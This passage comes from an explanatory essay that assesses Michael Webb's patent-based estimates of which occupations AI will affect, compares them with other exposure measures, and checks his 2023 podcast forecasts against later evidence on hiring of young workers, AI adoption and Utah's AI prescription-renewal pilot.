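The finding most relevant to Webb is that exposure of cognitive tasks was associated with higher employment growth between 1910 and 1970, but with lower growth between 1960 and 2020. A calculating machine could make an accountant more valuable, while later software took over part of the accountant's job. Exposure of manual tasks was associated with lower growth throughout the twentieth century. Webb's projection applies to AI a coefficient estimated from robots or software, and the reversal for cognitive tasks suggests that such a coefficient can change sign from one generation of technology to the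 next.

The earliest task lists are hard to check because official job descriptions began only in 1939. In a comment published with the study, the economist William Kerr worries that a language model may project today's information onto the past.

Kerr also describes a case that neither approach handles well. A Brazilian company, IONIC Health, developed equipment that lets staff operate hospital scanners remotely. Operators still do the same tasks, including running the scans, but each can look after several machines in different places instead of waiting beside one, so a hospital could need fewer operators.

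### Other measures give different rankings

RAND (2023), an American research organisation, used its own patent-based measure and found that nearly all occupations had some exposure to AI patents by 2020. The measures therefore differ mostly in how they rank occupations. RAND also found that the tasks people do least often have the highest exposure to technology patents in general. Webb's task weights account for how often a task is done, but they were nearly equal across the agriculture technicians' tasks, so his scores may give rare tasks more influence than their share of the working day warrants.

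Meindl and colleagues found no correlation between their patent scores and Webb's AI scores, probably mainly because they define the technology more widely. The "fourth industrial revolution" in their title covers the internet of things, smart offices and much else that connects machines to networks, across more than 300 technology fields of which AI is only one. Their separate scores for AI would make a fairer comparison. They also compare whole abstracts instead of titles, remove mentions of tools from the task descriptions, and pool similar tasks so that the activity counts for more than its setting.

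Another approach doesn't use patents. For *GPTs are GPTs* (2024), Eloundou, Manning and colleagues had people and the language model GPT-4 judge whether a language model could at least halve the time a task takes without lowering the quality of the work. Their preferred score gives half credit to tasks for which the model would need additional software.

| Measure | Evidence about the technology | What it compares with tasks | What raises an occupation's score |
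|---|---|---|---|
| Webb | 16,485 AI patents | Verb–noun pairs in titles | Phrases that are common in AI titles |
| Septiandri and colleagues | 24,758 American AI patents | Titles and abstracts | More tasks with one very similar patent |
| Meindl and colleagues | Patents on AI, connected devices and related technologies | Abstracts | More patents that resemble its tasks |
| Eloundou and colleagues | Ratings by people and GPT-4 | No patent text | More tasks that a language model could speed up |

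Eloundou and colleagues broadly agree with Webb that exposure tends to rise with pay, but the two rankings of occupations are less alike. Eloundou and colleagues' most exposed occupations include mathematicians, writers and translators, while Webb's include power plant operators, dispatchers and chemical engineers. A policy aimed at well-paid workers in general would look similar under either measure, but a retraining scheme for particular occupations would target different jobs.

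Such comparisons are easy to misread. Septiandri and colleagues, for instance, suggest that Webb's results put food service jobs among the highly exposed, because his AI scores rise with non-routine manual work. But Webb explains that the rating for non-routine manual work partly captures controlling equipment, and baristas have some of his lowest AI scores.

With records of actual use, researchers don't have to guess what AI can do. For *Which Economic Tasks are Performed with AI?* (2025), Handa, Tamkin and colleagues at Anthropic, the company that makes the chatbot Claude, matched millions of conversations to O\*NET tasks. Software development and writing made up nearly half of the use. Use was highest in occupations in the upper quarter of wages and lower at both extremes. This wage pattern resembles Webb's more closely than the occupations match his list. The study classed 57% of use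 as augmentation and 43% as automation, while Webb's scores don't distinguish between the two. But it covers only one company's customers, and a person who asks about computer code may not be a programmer. It also leaves out AI that people don't chat with, such as systems that control power plants, where Webb's patent measure is strongest.

Kerr considers the AI forecast by Schmidt and colleagues "closely aligned" with Webb's picture. In their main scenario, demand for the most educated occupations falls by 0.65% a year relative to the least educated, or about 6% over a decade. With Eloundou and colleagues' ratings, the fall is 1.21% a year. But the forecast is weak support for Webb because Schmidt and colleagues don't use AI patents to decide which tasks are exposed. They assume that AI can do cognitive tasks that need less than a year's preparation, and half as much of those that need one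 to five years. Under that assumption, relative demand for educated workers is bound to fall. The forecast also differs from Webb's picture in its details, since clerical and technical jobs do worse than managerial and professional ones.

Kerr doubts that AI should be treated as purely cognitive. Companies are investing heavily in robots that learn, and he says "all bets are off" about which occupations face the greatest threat if AI and robotics develop together. Webb defines a robot as any physical machine controlled by a computer, whether the computer runs ordinary software or AI, yet he scores robots and AI separately. A warehouse worker with a high robot score and a low AI score could still lose work if AI makes robots good enough to buy.

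## What did Webb say in 2023, and how has it held up?

In August 2023, nine months after ChatGPT was released, Webb discussed AI and jobs with Luisa Rodriguez for more than three hours on the podcast of 80,000 Hours, a non-profit that gives career advice. By then he had worked as a researcher at the AI company Google DeepMind and as an aide to Rishi Sunak in the British government. Rodriguez, Moore and colleagues (2023) published the transcript as *Michael Webb on whether AI will soon cause job loss, lower incomes*.

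### Patents as forecasts

Webb described a patent as a forecast backed by money. Filing one costs $10,000 to $20,000, he said, so inventors file only when they are fairly confident that somebody will use the invention. They file when adoption begins or three to five years before. If adoption takes 20 years, patents show early which tasks the technology will reach. He preferred using patents to asking hired raters, who are usually not experts in automating the jobs they rate.

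The fee discourages idle speculation, but it is a weak test because a large firm can easily afford to patent ideas it never uses, or to file mainly to keep rivals out.

Webb conceded in the interview that the scores are "very noisy" and that patents have plenty of problems as a measure, though he did not go through them. GPT-4 felt to him like "a completely different thing" from the AI that people were studying in 2018. *GPTs are GPTs* found a similar relation between pay and exposure, which gave him some comfort.

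Webb also gave an example of how badly experts can misjudge AI. In 2017, he asked colleagues at DeepMind when an algorithm would be able to write an undergraduate essay on Michel Foucault, a French philosopher known for being difficult. They all thought it was decades away, perhaps in the 2040s. When Webb first got access to GPT-3, he typed in an essay title from his own student days and got back what he considered a passable essay. He wasn't sure of the date, but estimated that three to five years had passed since he had asked his colleagues.

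This is only an anecdote, and Webb marked the essay himself. He concluded that his forecasts could be much too slow. He wasn't sure whether progress would continue at its recent speed or keep accelerating, so he assumed something in between. He also thought another jump as large as the one from GPT-3 to GPT-4 was likely within a year or two. There is no agreed way to measure such jumps, but progress was fast. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026), in *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, cite a software engineering benchmark on which AI scores rose from 4.4% in 2023 to 71.7% in 2024.

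Webb did not apply the Foucault story to patents, but it weakens the case for relying on them. His patent data also dates from 2017. If researchers at a leading laboratory thought that essay writing was more than 20 years away, few inventors would have paid $10,000 to patent a method for it. Pooling thousands of patents evens out individual inventors' mistakes, but not a mistake that nearly all of them share.

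### Were lawyers and doctors exposed?

Webb told Rodriguez that AI exposure peaks at about the 88th percentile of pay, and he named lawyers, accountants and doctors among the exposed occupations. Yet in the 2020 draft of his paper, he had described both lawyers and doctors as lightly exposed. Earlier in the interview, he had listed clinical laboratory technicians, chemical engineers, optometrists, power plant operators and dispatchers as the most exposed occupations.

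When Webb named lawyers and doctors in the interview, he may have had GPT-4 in mind, or he may have assumed that well-known jobs at a highly exposed pay level must be exposed too. A pay level's average exposure doesn't show that any particular job at that level is exposed. It would be a mistake to quote the remark as a result of the patent scores.

The discrepancy also affects his next point, that the exposed jobs are often the most regulated, so their professional bodies can "pull up the drawbridge". Doctors have the American Medical Association to do this, but taxi dispatchers have no comparable body. If the patent scores are right, regulation will protect fewer of the exposed workers than Webb suggested.

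### From exposure to jobs

Webb did not think high exposure had to mean mass unemployment. Suppose a household spends £400 a month on groceries, and automation on farms, in lorries and in food factories cuts the bill to £50. The farmers and drivers lose their jobs, but every household now has £350 a month to spend on things like restaurant meals or a therapist, which pays for other people's work. If everybody tries to rent a better flat instead, rents rise and landlords have the extra money to spend. Some people might choose to work fewer hours, which leaves more work for others.

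Webb called it an "iron law of economics" that the money saved has to go somewhere. But it creates jobs only if people spend it on things that still need human labour, and he relied on history to argue that they would. The savings also have to reach customers, a problem Webb recognised when he discussed the AI industry. He said that three suppliers are not much better than a monopoly, and that it takes about ten before competition pushes prices close to cost. He thought governments might eventually cap AI companies' profits, as they do for water companies.

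Within a single business, the effect on jobs can go either way, as it did for bank tellers. If AI let each salesperson bring in £50,000 instead of £10,000, most companies would keep the whole sales force and take the extra revenue. A care home whose nurses became twice as productive might dismiss half of them.

Even a firm that wants fewer workers may not need to dismiss anyone. Webb's example was McDonald's, where he said people stay for about six months on average. If the company automated everything and stopped hiring, it would have almost no staff within a year. He recalled from his own research that as British manufacturing shrank between 1990 and 2010, the number of 25-year-olds working in it fell by 90% while the number of 55-year-olds rose. He warned that these figures might be slightly off. He said the people who suffer most are older workers in towns with one large employer, who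 often take a lasting pay cut of around 25% when a plant closes.

### Young workers since ChatGPT

So far, the evidence fits well with Webb's point about hiring. Brynjolfsson and colleagues used ADP payroll records covering 3.5 to 5 million employees a month. They ranked occupations by the ratings in *GPTs are GPTs*, not by Webb's scores. Between November 2022 and June 2026, employment of 22- to 25-year-olds fell by about 11% in the two most exposed fifths of occupations and grew by about 10% in the other three. Young workers' employment in the exposed occupations was therefore about 19% lower than if it had grown at the same rate as in the others (0.89 / 1.10 ≈ 0.81). Experienced workers showed no comparable gap.

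The gap comes from hiring, since the rate at which young workers left their jobs fell in both the most and the least exposed occupations. But Brynjolfsson and colleagues also cite suggestive evidence of more layoffs among exposed graduates in California, so there may be exceptions.

It is much less clear that AI is responsible. In the main regression, young workers' employment fell by 18 percentage points more in the most exposed fifth of occupations than in the least exposed. Adjusting for the share of people in each occupation with degrees cuts this to 9 points, with a margin of error that includes zero. The gap is also larger in the ADP data than in national surveys. *AI-exposed jobs deteriorated before ChatGPT* (2026) argues that conditions in these jobs were already getting worse in 2022, before ChatGPT was released.

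The three economists addressed one rival explanation in *Canaries, Interest Rates, and Timing* (2026), arguing that interest rates do not explain why entry-level hiring fell so much more than other hiring. Their August revision adds that the gap kept widening long after rates peaked. It also reports that by November 2022 the exposed occupations had returned to roughly their pre-pandemic position relative to others, so the later fall was more than a return to normal. This is a fair reply on timing, but it doesn't address education, and the economists do not claim to have shown cause and effect.

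Unemployment figures are less alarming. Fairlie and Wu (2026), in *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates*, found no significant rise in recent graduates' unemployment in the summer of 2026, relative to older graduates or to young people without degrees. This held when they included people who wanted a job but were not officially unemployed. Atkinson and Yamco (2026), in *Young Workers’ Employment Drops in Occupations with High AI Exposure*, linked AI exposure to falling employment only among younger workers, and judged the effect on overall unemployment to be slight.

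These findings are compatible with the ADP results if young people who cannot get into exposed occupations find work in others, as Webb would expect. But not all of them have found other work, since total employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the ADP sample fell by about 2% while it grew in every older age group.

Webb's account also leaves open whether fewer young people enter an occupation because they avoid it or because employers cut back. He emphasised young people avoiding occupations with poor prospects, which makes workers scarce and can raise pay. He suspected that this had happened in radiology, where many people had expected AI to replace workers. If employers are cutting back, there should instead be downward pressure on pay. Brynjolfsson and colleagues find that employment has adjusted rather than base pay, which doesn't clearly favour either explanation.

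### Call centres

Webb had a hunch that workers who lost their jobs to language models would be better placed than displaced factory workers had been, because office work tends to be in cities with other employers. He mentioned call centres in remote areas as an exception.

Customer service staff, many of whom work in call centres, show the same split by age as other exposed workers. Since ChatGPT appeared, employment has fallen among those early in their careers and has held fairly steady or grown among older ones, according to SIEPR, an economic policy institute at Stanford. These figures come from the same ADP records, so they are not independent evidence, and a breakdown by age cannot test Webb's hunch about cities.

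The figures also don't show what the young people who missed out on jobs did instead. If they found other work for less pay, Webb would be right that people find new jobs, but they would still be worse off.

### How fast is AI spreading?

Webb said that electricity and computers each took about 30 years to reach 50% adoption, counting from 1894 for electricity and 1971 for computers. Computers and software were close to 0% of the American capital stock in 1970, about 2% in 1990 and 8% in 2000.

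One of his examples was AT&T, the American telephone monopoly. Automatic switching dates from 1892, but the number of human operators did not peak until 1920, and the last of them worked until about 1980. Converting an exchange had a high fixed cost, so it paid off in a city with many operators but not in a village with one. Operators also did tasks besides connecting calls, and the company had built its procedures around them.

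Webb expected language models to spread faster. A model can do many kinds of work from the first day, whereas many early buyers of the Apple II computer wanted it for a single spreadsheet program. OpenAI has already paid for the training, so one person can start using a model for the price of a subscription. Models can also write the code that connects them to a company's old systems, which used to be slow and expensive. But he expected large companies to hold back because they are liable for mistakes, and because they can get a better model and learn from other firms' errors by waiting.

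Webb was right that people would take up the technology quickly. OpenAI announced in October 2025 that ChatGPT had more than 800 million weekly users, less than three years after its release. Brynjolfsson and colleagues cite surveys from 2024 and 2025 in which close to half of American workers used AI. On that measure, AI spread as far in about three years as electricity and computers did in thirty.

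But someone who asks a chatbot to tidy up an email counts as a user, while AT&T's long delay was in rebuilding its operations. There is much less sign that firms are rebuilding their operations around AI. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a review of research on AI's capabilities and risks, describes national studies from Denmark and the United States that find no discernible link between AI and overall employment. Fairlie and Wu suggest that 2026 may be the first year in which enough people use AI at work for its effects on graduates to show. Webb's 30-year comparison greatly overestimated how long individuals would take to start using AI, but it could still prove about right for changes in how firms produce things.

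### Can AI prescribe medicine?

Webb expected delay mainly because governments and professional bodies would get in the way. He asked Rodriguez whether, in ten years, a language model would be legally able to prescribe a drug that the patient could collect from a pharmacy. He thought the models were already good enough. He would not predict any particular case, but he was sure interest groups would hold up change "for a pretty long time".

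Utah has already allowed part of this. It is letting an AI system from the company Doctronic renew prescriptions for 192 drugs that treat chronic conditions such as diabetes and depression, according to *Utah's Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* (2026). A doctor must check the first 250 renewals in each class of drug. After that the system can work alone, with a random check of about 10% of prescriptions, as the law firm Dinsmore explains in *The Chatbot Will See You Now*.

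State and federal rules would normally forbid this. Utah waived them, and the federal drug regulator has signalled that it does not plan to intervene, according to the Associated Press' *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026). *Utah's AI prescription pilot alarms its medical board* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the board wants the pilot halted. The state nonetheless authorised an AI system in October 2026 to issue first-time prescriptions for acne, though KLIF's *Can AI Prescribe Medicine?* (2026) notes that doctors must review every case.

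Webb was right to expect resistance from the medical profession, but he gave less thought to the possibility that a government would side with the technology company against doctors. Still, he described something closer to a chatbot diagnosing a new complaint and prescribing for it without a doctor. Neither scheme allows that, and the ten-year period he gave runs until 2033.

### Growth and unemployment in the long run

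It is too early to judge Webb's larger claims. Tom Davidson, an earlier guest on the podcast, had argued that AI could automate research itself and cause explosive economic growth. When Rodriguez asked him about this, Webb agreed that language models would speed up research. But he argued that an invention adds nothing to the economy until people adopt it, and that each new round of inventions would face the same regulators and cautious managers. He expected more growth than most economists, but thought 30% a year indefinitely was unlikely.

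Webb admitted that he and Davidson could go on for ever, one naming bottlenecks and the other dismissing them, because they had no agreed test. He also did not expect economic statistics to give an early answer. They are "more of a rear-view mirror", he said, so weak growth figures in the first few years would not refute Davidson.

Rodriguez also asked what would happen if AI could do 50% or 90% of all tasks. Webb replied that this had happened before, since about 90% of American jobs were on farms in 1790 and 1.7% are today. But he also said the share fell in nearly a straight line until about 1960, which is roughly five percentage points of the workforce per decade. If AI took over 90% of jobs in ten years, workers would have to move to other work about 17 times as fast. Webb accepted that speed matters a great deal, but he expected that shortages of capital and the need to keep the economy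 running would limit the speed of the change.

He also pointed out that much work is not cognitive. People would still want humans to look after children and the elderly. There might be too few workers to do this, because people study for longer, spend longer in retirement and work fewer hours. The average American working week fell from 70 hours in 1870 to about 35.

This is a better argument about jobs than about pay. Later in the interview, Webb said a doctor who only added empathy to a chatbot's diagnosis would earn much less than doctors do now, because empathy is not rare. The same would apply to many caring jobs, and he suggested minimum wages and better education as ways to keep pay up. He also thought AI might follow the pattern of Britain's Industrial Revolution, when inequality rose for decades before it fell, although his paper had projected a narrower gap between high and low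 earners.

In all of this, Webb assumed there would be no world war, new pandemic or AI takeover. He was fairly optimistic about the economics but "quite pessimistic" about whether democracy would survive and whether the United States and China would avoid a war.
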